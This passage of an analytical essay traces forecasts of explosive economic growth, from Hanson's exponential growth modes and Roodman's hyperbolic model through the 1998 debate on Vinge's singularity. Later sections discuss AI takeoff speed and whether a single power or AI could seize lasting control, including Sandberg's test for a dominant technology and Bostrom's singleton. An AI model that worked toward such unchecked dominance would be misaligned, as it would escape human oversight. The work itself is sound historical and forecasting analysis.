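When Hal Finney read a version that gave the date in the last row as 2019, he told Hanson that he had first taken it for a typing error. The date is when the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's. At that point the economy should be growing at a rate halfway between the two modes' rates, doubling in about 12.5 years. The 6.3-year doubling time is Hanson's estimate of what the economy would reach once the transition is complete, and the world economy has never doubled that fast.

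Much of the modern economy must then still belong to the "old" mode, so "farming" and "industry" are poor labels. Hanson suggested that the new mode might be science, or the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. His evidence, which he called weak, was that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double.

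### From 6.3 years to two weeks

Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, its doubling time will be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

The precision depends on choosing the CES form. The plain sum has the same number of free parameters and fits almost as well, with a modestly larger total squared error. But it includes the unexplained 58-year term, which was only about 15 times as fast as farming and was followed by a term only four times as fast again. Including those smaller jumps, Hanson got possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, a range of about 80-fold. The CES result also depends on industry's estimated doubling time of 6.3 years. If the true figure is the 15 years (about 783 weeks) that the world had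 actually experienced, the speed-ups for hunting and farming give next doubling times of about 5 and 3 weeks. Industry's own speed-up over farming then falls from 145 times to about 60, which gives 13 weeks.

The date of the next jump is less certain than its speed. Hanson first assumed that each mode multiplies output by about as much as an earlier one did. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, but it had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry, so on this assumption the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072. When he counted only the doublings while a mode dominates, he got 2067, 2075 or 2120. He concluded that the change would probably come within a century.

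To show how abrupt such a transition could be, he drew one in which the economy's doubling time falls to 2.3 weeks, with the first noticeable effect in 2041. That year the growth rate is 6% higher than before, so growth of 4% would become about 4.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

Hanson thought a new growth mode might already exist on a scale too small to affect total growth, as farming did for several thousand years. One could therefore look for small activities that are already growing at the new speed, but there would be little time to find them. An activity that makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every 2.3 weeks would be as large as everything else in about 46 weeks.

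The curves do not explain why a new mode starts when it does. Taken literally, they imply that every mode has existed from the beginning. Extended backwards, the farming term of the plain sum falls below the output needed to support one person at around 25,000 BC, and before that it describes nothing real. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A larger economy may also be more likely to discover a faster mode because it makes more attempts.

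### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35 by 2000, and the CES combination predicted a factor of 22. In his data, output grew by a factor of 37. The CES model did worse mainly because it put the transition to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, very close to the later estimate of 6.3, so Hanson had more confidence in his estimates of growth rates than in his estimates of transition dates.

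The test is weaker than it looks because the mode that dominated the twentieth century was already under way in 1900. It shows that the models could project a transition in progress, but the forecast of two-week doublings is about one that has not begun. The figure of 37 also includes De Long's correction for better and more varied goods, which quadrupled his estimate of growth between 1800 and 2000. If he spread the correction evenly, it doubled the estimate for the twentieth century, and conventional figures would show output growing only about 18 times.

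A harder test is to apply the rule to farming. Multiplying farming's growth rate by either of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 3.7 or 5.9 years. These are close to the fitted 6.3 years, but the world economy has never doubled nearly that fast.

### How the forecast changed

The forecast became more extreme over two and a half years. In the earliest version, posted on 5 June 1998 as *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians to expect a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In September, Finney summarised the new paper as suggesting a two-year doubling time within a few decades, and possibly a more dramatic change a few years later. In a paper on machine workers posted the same month, Hanson took the projection to mean a change around 2025. In October 1999, Finney still gave a doubling time of one to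 two years, followed by one of weeks.

On 22 March 2000, Hanson announced a revision in which the next doubling time was "measured in weeks, not years". By then he distinguished sharp from smooth transitions and no longer counted the 58-year term as a mode, which left only large jumps to extrapolate from. In April, he called the result "a fantastic and radical prediction". The abstract of the final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, from late 2000, gives the doubling time as "days, not years".

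His wording became more cautious as the numbers became more dramatic, and the cautious wording describes the evidence better. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. The final version, as quoted in Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, says "could see" instead, and its abstract says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

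Replying to Finney's message of October 1999, Hanson wrote that four modes could not justify projecting dozens more, but that projecting one or maybe two was probably safe. He found such curve fitting much more informative than speculation about nanotechnology and AI, at least for the near term. Physical limits would come soon in any case. Even a slow new mode that doubled output every two years would last only 40 years if it ran for twenty doublings, which is more doublings than any mode of economic growth had gone through so far.

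### Growth that never settles down

Other researchers see no steps in the record. They fit a single curve on which growth speeds up continuously, because a larger population or economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. With ln' again marking a growth rate, the basic equation is

ln'Y = s × Y^B.

Growth is exponential if B is 0 and *hyperbolic* if B is above 0, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If B is 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

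In 1960, the physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Open Philanthropy, they evidently chose the date as a joke. World population has since fallen far below the curve because birth rates began to fall soon after they published. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the idea a firmer basis with a model in which more people make more discoveries, which support more people. Using population data up to 1960, he estimated B at about 1.2.

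Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output and added chance. (The paper is from June 2020, and he posted it to a public preprint server in May 2026.) In simplified form, his equation is

ln'Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where δ is mostly depreciation, the rate at which productive capacity decays. The shocks allow for accidents such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at .55, with a standard error of .05. The model gives infinite output at some finite date as a practical certainty, with a median date of 2047.

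A rough calculation shows how such a date arises. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B at .55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, so the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. All the remaining doublings would take about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median is earlier because his fitted curve has the world economy growing faster today than it actually is.

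Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output starts to explode but then falls to zero. Growth can also accelerate forever without output becoming infinite at any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that reaching infinity at a finite date requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. People need decades to raise and educate the next generation of inventors, so a loop that runs through population can't speed up this way.

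### Counting parameters

Hanson had also fitted a hyperbola to his data. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of exponentials and 1.7% for the CES combination. But those two curves have more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better whether or not they are true.

| Model | Free parameters | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 8 (a size and a growth rate for each) | next doubling time between 18 days and 4 years |
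| CES combination of three | 8 (three sizes, three rates, two powers) | next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Simple hyperbola | 3 (a scale, an exponent and a date) | infinite population in 2026, or infinite output in 2004 |
| Roodman's model | 4 (s, B, δ and the size of the shocks) | infinite output, with a median date of 2047 |

If the 54 errors were independent, five extra parameters would not come close to explaining the gap between 10% and 1.8%. But Hanson noticed that his largest errors came in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points share their errors and the data contain much less information than 54 independent observations would. A hyperbola also does badly in this comparison because its last few points lie close to the date when it reaches infinity, where a small mistake in the date produces a huge error. Roodman avoids this by predicting each observation from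 the one before it.

Growth in the century after 1820 was faster than his model predicts, and growth since 1960 has been persistently slower. A step-like industrial revolution followed by steady growth would produce this pattern. But recent growth doesn't fit Hanson's curve well either. Its CES form implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000, but it took 19.

Smaller families can explain why growth stopped accelerating. Until about 1880, higher output led to more people and therefore more ideas, but since then people in richer countries have had fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that this broke the feedback loop and has kept growth roughly constant since about 1900. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that limits set by human fertility might not apply once machines can replace human labour.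 More output would then pay for more machine workers, which could restore the loop. On this view, the long-run record supports a jump only if such machines arrive, and the fitted curves cannot predict when they will.

### Invented data and too few transitions

Most of the data points before 1500 are guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found that the best-grounded of the newer archaeological estimates conflict at least weakly with hyperbolic growth. He thinks that a single change of pace around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well, and that there is less reason to expect another explosion than people had supposed.

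One commenter on the essay accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 were too noisy to use. Growth in that period looks faster than in the previous ten thousand years, but the difference could disappear if the population estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5. Historical databases give that estimate an uncertainty of about 75% either way. The commenter still preferred continuous acceleration to a series of three exponentials, because the series uses about twice as many parameters as Roodman's model and because growth since 1500, where the data are much better, has sped up more gradually than the series allows.

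Roodman tested the sensitivity of his result by raising or lowering all the early figures, the oldest by a factor of up to 2.7. The median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover errors that vary from date to date, which could make a step look like a smooth curve. Adding three guesses from before 10,000 BC has a larger effect. Starting from one million BC, the refitted model gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal debate.

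He also found problems with the two prehistoric figures Hanson used. The genetic estimate for 2 million BC counts only the breeding population from which modern people descend, and other humans may have been alive at the time. The estimate of half a million for around 750,000 BC seems to come from a multiplication error. Its source assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.65 million people. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so the corrected figure would imply no growth during the hunting era.

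Hanson's doubling time for hunters may still be roughly right. The older guesses he rejected put the world's population at 125,000 in one million BC. Growth from there to about 4 million in 10,000 BC means five doublings in 990,000 years, or one every 198,000 years, not far from his 224,000. Steady growth over such a span is much less certain.

Having too few transitions to study is a harder problem to fix than poor data. Hanson extrapolated from three speed-ups, one of which depends on comparing the size of brains with the size of an economy. If Garfinkel is right that only the industrial revolution shows up clearly, then Hanson was right to look for steps, and the hyperbolic model of growth is wrong. But we can't tell from a single step how large steps usually are or how long they take to arrive.

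### Is modern growth exponential at all?

Both views assume that growth within the modern period is at least exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this assumption for total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not explain. This corresponds to A in Hanson's equations. Exponential growth raises productivity by a constant percentage each year, while additive growth raises it by a constant amount, so the percentage increase falls over time.

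American productivity since the Second World War fits the additive pattern. If its 1947 level is set to 1, it rises by about 0.025 every year. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. Many economists have puzzled over this slowdown, which follows directly from additive growth.

Jones and colleagues compared how well the two models predicted productivity ten years ahead, using American data from 1890 to 2022. Even when they started by strongly presuming exponential growth, the evidence almost entirely favoured the additive model. The additive model also did better in most of 23 countries, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. They also found no sustained exponential productivity growth in the fast-growing Asian economies they examined, including Korea, Taiwan and China.

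The result does not rule out jumps. The yearly increase in American productivity rose in the 1930s from about .02 to about .07, with the 1890 level set to 1. The paper connects this rise to the large-scale use of several new technologies. Neither model could have predicted it from earlier data, which suggests that the timing of another jump would also be hard to predict.

Additive productivity growth weakens Hanson's figure of 6.3 years much more than it weakens his model of machine workers. Total output can still grow exponentially if population and capital do. But if productivity gains shrink in percentage terms between steps, the industrial mode need not be moving towards the faster constant rate from which he projects two-week doublings. In the model of machine workers, falling computer prices drive almost all of the growth. If general technology stopped improving, growth in that model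 would drop only from 45% to about 41% a year.

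## What did the critics of 1998 find wrong with Vinge's singularity?

In the summer of 1998, while Hanson was fitting his growth curves, he also organised a debate about a more extreme forecast. Vernor Vinge expected machines smarter than people to transform the world almost overnight, in ways nobody could predict. If the change came that fast, there might be no new growth mode to measure, and if nobody could predict its results, there was little point in working out the wages and growth rates that would follow.

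### What Vinge had claimed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" along with their users, people might merge more closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three routes depended largely on improvements in hardware, which had been steady for decades.

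Vinge based his argument for rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such simulations even faster, and they would also design smarter machines. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge chose the word "singularity" for a point at which old models of the world stop working, and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

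Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A human mind on fast hardware, such as one of Hanson's uploads, would be only weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind, because a dog that thought very fast for a thousand years would still have a dog's mind. He based his claims about strangeness on the strong kind.

The essay describes how the forecast could fail. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

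### Thirteen comments

In August 1998, Hanson told the Extropians in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, including the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the quantum-computing researcher Michael Nielsen, the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko, and Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Good, Drexler and Moravec were invited but did not contribute. Neither did the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, so Hanson was the only economist.

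Vinge replied to each comment, and an open discussion on the mailing list followed for two weeks from 6 September. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity usually ranged so widely that nobody examined any one idea for long. He hoped that focusing on one person's views would help. Vinge warned him that teaching might make him slow or brief (*Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, 1998).

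### Is the other side unknowable?

Most of the thirteen critics accepted that a machine could equal a human mind, which people who heard Vinge's talks usually doubted. The critics most often objected to his claim that the singularity is an "opaque wall" beyond which we can't predict the future.

Bostrom thought the singularity fairly likely but complained that the word had at least three meanings. In the version of his comment reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), he calls them verticality (technology develops extremely fast), superintelligence (somebody creates superhuman AI), and unpredictability (we can foresee nothing beyond a certain date, except perhaps what follows from physics). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether a singularity without unpredictability would still count as one.

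Bostrom regarded unpredictability as a very strong claim, because it means that such knowledge is impossible. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If many agents were competing, which he doubted, one could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. And since superintelligent minds could reshape the world to suit their values, one could forecast a great deal by asking what their creators were likely to value.

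That last prediction assumes that the creators succeed in building the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but treated this as a serious mistake that one could set aside. If such mistakes are common, we can predict much less from the creators' intentions.

Nielsen pointed out that people can predict an event without being certain of it. Nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen then looked for limits that would apply to any machine, however intelligent. Special relativity gives strong reasons to think that signals can't travel faster than light. In 1982, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover new limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

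Nielsen took another example from computer science, the Succinct Circuit Value problem, in which one must work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of the circuit. No ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that this had been proved for quantum computers too, but computer scientists only expected it and had no proof. He conceded that limits of this kind are "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economies, which is what most people would want to know.

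Hanson objected to one of Vinge's favourite comparisons, that we would understand posthumans no better than a goldfish understands us. He argued that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can, and also have sciences of the mind. Our general language and reasoning should let us grasp the nature of many minds more capable than our own, at least if somebody explained them to us. Large groups already understand things that no single member does. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can foresee nothing.

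Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar case using the theory of computation. A wristwatch differs in kind from a computer, but a small computer can in principle run any program a large one can, given enough time and memory. He thought people were already like the computer rather than the wristwatch. Yudkowsky replied on the mailing list with a thought experiment in which a trained, immortal chimpanzee simulates a human brain by hand. The chimpanzee carries out every step correctly but has no idea what the human is thinking. This is a good answer to Sullivan, because it is possible to run a mind without understanding it. It is weaker against Hanson, who relied on people's ability to form concepts, not just to follow rules.

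Partial understanding may be enough for many purposes. Hal Finney observed that butterflies know nothing about human thought, but they avoid large animals, and so correctly predict the one thing about humans that matters to them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection might similarly predict a few broad features of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else.

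In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had no decisive argument for it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition because of everything going on beneath it. By 7 September, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he turned to timing.

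### Would smarter minds improve themselves ever faster?

Hanson's comment describes an engineer who works on making herself 1% smarter. If being smarter makes her faster, and the next 1% is no harder than the last, each improvement takes a little less time. If the first takes a year, her intelligence grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite after about a century.

The result depends on the task staying equally hard. If each improvement is 1% harder than the one before, her extra ability is only just enough to keep up, and every step takes a year. Hanson thought people generally make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further years of study eventually falls. Factory workers get faster with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but the rise did not accelerate.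 Computers had made chip designers far more capable, yet chips did not improve any faster, because designing them had become harder.

The example of chips is the most relevant, because better chips help engineers design the next ones. The steady pace of improvement suggests that this help roughly offset the growing difficulty of making further improvements. The two might not balance if designers suddenly became a thousand times faster. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, still finds that the case for runaway self-improvement depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. His criticism of their arguments doesn't establish how hard each further improvement will be.

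Hanson also argued that faster thinking would bring a one-time drop in the cost of some kinds of production, which would raise world output but not make it grow faster afterwards. If a larger economy does speed up growth, he added, the historical trend already includes that effect, because it has been at work for thousands of years.

### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More distinguished two steps that Vinge had treated as one: from human-level AI to superintelligence, and from superintelligence to a transformed world. He expected human-level AI to arrive at some point but doubted that it would quickly improve itself, because human scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not worked out how to raise it. Chislenko raised a related doubt, saying that if engineers could model the intelligence of a small insect and then got computers a million times faster, they would have "a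 lot of very fast insects".

More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. A superintelligence would need money, and it would have to work with people, companies and slower machines, and wait for the results of experiments. Businesses had likewise used computers for decades before becoming visibly more productive, because they first had to reorganise their work.

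More's argument is strongest for one or a few superintelligences. He accepted that their effect depends on how many there are and how far they outperform people, and that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements. But he gave no reason to think superintelligent minds would stay rare. Software is easy to copy, and in Hanson's growth model the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. More's point about experiments and institutions holds however many superintelligences there are.

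### Yudkowsky's dissent

In his comment, Yudkowsky announced that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He was confident that superintelligent minds would work out what is truly good, though he later abandoned that confidence. He expected accelerating progress and social upheaval that might last a generation, after which somebody would write a "seed" AI, a program able to improve its own design. The seed could start far below human level and rise to superintelligence in "a fraction of a second".

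On the mailing list, Yudkowsky and Hanson first argued about how AI research makes progress. Yudkowsky saw a few big successes among many failures, and counted among the successes neural networks and EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, they would fit on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that most of the knowledge had to consist of small insights that take years to accumulate. Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO, and was now collecting huge numbers of everyday facts in a project called CYC.

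The one-page test is clever, but a short idea can still require years of detailed work before it is useful. Later AI drew far more on neural networks than on CYC, but neural networks also needed many small improvements and enormous amounts of data to work so well.

Yudkowsky thought human history was a poor guide because evolution had improved people from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. Hanson replied that cultures also improve themselves, by choosing what to teach the young. When Yudkowsky cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons as a sudden break, Hanson said that such breaks had changed growth rates without causing sudden jumps in size, and that the Cro-Magnon population had not risen a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history suggested faster growth in future but gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

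Hanson's later work makes this distinction less comforting. In the 2000 version of his growth curves, output could double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which would multiply it a hundredfold in about nine to fifteen weeks. At that pace, a change in the growth rate would look very much like a jump.

On 17 September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to choose the comparisons he would accept as evidence, and suggested several, from the evolution of life to the growth of cities. Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He said he had written a design for a seed AI and did not need analogies. He hypothesized that a mind roughly five times as intelligent as a human would very rapidly acquire nanotechnology and become billions of times as intelligent. He said the valid reasons for believing this were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

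Hanson asked Yudkowsky what "times human" meant, since computers were already many times faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring a mind by the income it could earn, and the speed of change by economic growth. Income is a poor measure for a mind that can take what it wants without trading, but Yudkowsky offered no alternative. Without an agreed measure, they could hardly have settled what would count as a fast takeoff.

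### The argument from Moore's law

The closest thing to a calculation Hanson could find was in *Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay on Yudkowsky's website. Computers double in speed about every two years because human researchers keep finding ways to improve them. If computers can do this research as well as humans around 2035, they will take two years to double computer speeds. They will then think twice as fast, so the next doubling will take two years of their own time but only one year of ours. The one after that will take six months, and so on, so the speed will become infinite four years after the start.

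On 18 September, Hanson considered whether the doubling time was supposed to depend on all of humanity's brainpower or only on the brainpower spent on computer research. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and the brainpower spent on computer research had grown greatly over half a century, but the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion to either. He doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve it. He had no figures on how many people worked on computer hardware, though, and asked whether anyone else did.

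These are good questions, but they concern the number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario makes each researcher faster. Adding a second person doesn't always halve the time a job takes, because some steps have to wait for others, but doubling one person's thinking speed does if the job consists entirely of thinking. The scenario therefore depends on two testable assumptions, that each doubling requires no more thought than the last and that nothing in chip development has to wait for physical processes. The table shows how the doubling time, in months, changes if either assumption is false.

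| Doubling | Both assumptions hold | Each doubling needs twice the thought | Building and testing always take 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 24 | 13.5 |
| Third | 6 | 24 | 8.3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 24 | 4.3 |
| In the long run | infinite speed after 4 years | steady progress | nearly 3 |

If chips get harder to design as fast as their designers improve, progress does not accelerate. Hanson thought this had been the case so far. If the only obstacle is the three months needed to build and test each new chip, chip speeds never become infinite but end up doubling almost four times a year, so the takeoff could still be very fast.

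Yudkowsky didn't defend the calculation. The day before Hanson's message, he had already called arguments from Moore's law "specious" unless they came from someone who could say exactly how engineers would reach a given speed. He now explained that the scenario was an introduction to positive feedback, not a description of a plausible future. He considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. His real claim was that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened.

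Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design and simulate the next, so they were not the "constant, unenhanced minds" of Yudkowsky's essay. This feedback had so far produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason for the next step to make it explosive.

Yudkowsky ended by claiming that he could build an AI with superhuman technological abilities within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He never had a research programme of that size, so the claim was never tested.

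### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff or nothing

The discussion helped establish a vocabulary that writers still use. On 16 September, Vinge divided the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. The terms did not yet have fixed meanings. Hanson quotes Vinge as saying that a soft takeoff would take "about a century", but in Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), it takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

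Vinge called it foolish to bet, and then gave a ranking:

1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning very large numbers of small computers working together.
2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complex software.
3. In a tie, people made more intelligent by their machines, and "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humans and machines are merging into one global organism. Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff.

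The most dramatic outcome and complete failure both depend on the same uncertainty about software. Vinge imagined a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Hardware a million times better than today's would bring only twice the gain of hardware a thousand times better. Analysts in 2050 would then say that superhuman AI had obviously been impossible all along.

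He also suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept writing out exactly what their systems should do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. This was among the most useful forecasts in the symposium because people could check it long before the singularity itself. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and often surprise the people who train them, fit his description well.

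Vinge hoped he was wrong about the speed of the takeoff. A soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer", he wrote, and would make it a matter of life and death to think about superhuman minds in advance. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two states, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, would spy on each other's AI programmes and take growing risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause human extinction.

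### "O.K. Uncle"

Hanson conceded the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle" and saying he had been mistaken to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion. It seemed to him that Vinge meant by "singularity" only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but they were not part of the concept, and he wasn't willing to elaborate on them or defend them.

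The concession makes sense given Vinge's replies. He still favoured the strong claim about unknowability, but only as an intuition, and he denied that anything would become infinite. He treated hard and soft takeoffs as scenarios to explore and admitted that his scenarios were inconsistent with each other, so an objection to one did not refute the others. Hanson was a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid progress, which was that machines can run simulations faster than brains can. But Vinge never said how much a given increase in computing speed would accelerate progress, and Hanson needed to know that to test the claim.

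Yudkowsky agreed with part of this diagnosis. In a message that Hanson quoted, he called Vinge's view correct but too abstract to debate until someone added a specific model. He offered to supply one, telling Hanson that Vinge was busy. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Two days after the concession, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and others, and each describes it in terms of his own field.

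In a more practical comment, Mitchell Porter had proposed that people list the assumptions on which their scenarios differed, and then model how the difficulty of raising intelligence depends on the resources available. Hanson announced his model of machine workers less than two weeks after the discussion closed. Its scope is narrower than Porter's proposal, because its machines take over human jobs without becoming smarter than people.

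The reprint of the symposium in *The Transhumanist Reader* gives a different impression from the original. More and Vita-More kept the comments by Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson, More, Nielsen and Sandberg. They left out five contributors, including Yudkowsky, whose comment argued most strongly for a sudden takeoff.

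## Would one power take control, or would many compete?

The critics of 1998 argued mostly about how fast superhuman minds would change the world, and less about how many of them would end up running it. Hanson assumed a competitive market, as economists usually do, and worked out what copying would change. In his 1994 article, he supposed that many lenders would finance copies and that there would be too many willing families for any of them to hold wages up. In his growth models, investors add machine workers whenever wages exceed what a machine has to earn, which requires that anyone with money be free to build one.

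Some of his results would hold even without competition. Suppose a single company owned all the machine workers and charged the most profitable price. With the numbers from his simplest growth model, it would charge roughly two to four times what a machine worker costs, depending on how much other capital adjusts. Wages would fall more slowly at first and stay higher than under competition, but they would eventually halve every two years, and growth would still settle at about 45% a year. A world government could change far more, because it could restrict copying or ignore prices.

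Hanson expected uploads to affect politics. A large family of copies would have an obvious candidate to represent it in a legislature, and "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. But he saw no clear military implications beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. Soldiers with recent backups wouldn't need to fear death, which he treated as one more case of labour getting cheaper. He thought this had little bearing on whether attack is easier than defence, or whether armies can grow faster than economies.

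### Sandberg's test for a dominant technology

In his comment for the symposium, Anders Sandberg asked whether rapid progress would leave one small group far ahead of everybody else. He called a technology "dominant" if it gives its first owner practically unlimited power over all others, and he listed what that would take:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding or infiltration.
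- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar or a competing technology.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected that the first group to have superintelligence or nanotechnology would not be able to control its development either, because there would already be earlier research, competing groups and prototypes.

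He also thought that knowledge spreads too easily for a small group to stay ahead in every field. People read each other's publications, and an advanced group gains by trading with a less advanced one, so it has a reason to teach its customers. As knowledge grows, a project also needs more kinds of specialist, and a small group that hired all the experts it lacked would no longer be small. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing by itself would be between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

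Copying uploads weakens this last argument, because a company with one upload from each profession and enough computers could staff a small nation by itself. Cheap, tireless observers would also help it detect rivals, which the United States found hard to do in the 1940s. Sandberg's point about prototypes and competing groups is stronger, though a short lead matters more when growth is very fast.

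### Bostrom's singleton

In the same symposium, Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents. The Extropians already called this view his "singleton thesis". On 20 September 1998, Mitchell Porter announced on their mailing list that he had settled the open questions about the singularity by flipping a coin, and that the thesis had turned out to be correct.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used *singleton* for an arrangement in which a single agency at the top could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a single dominant machine would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open.

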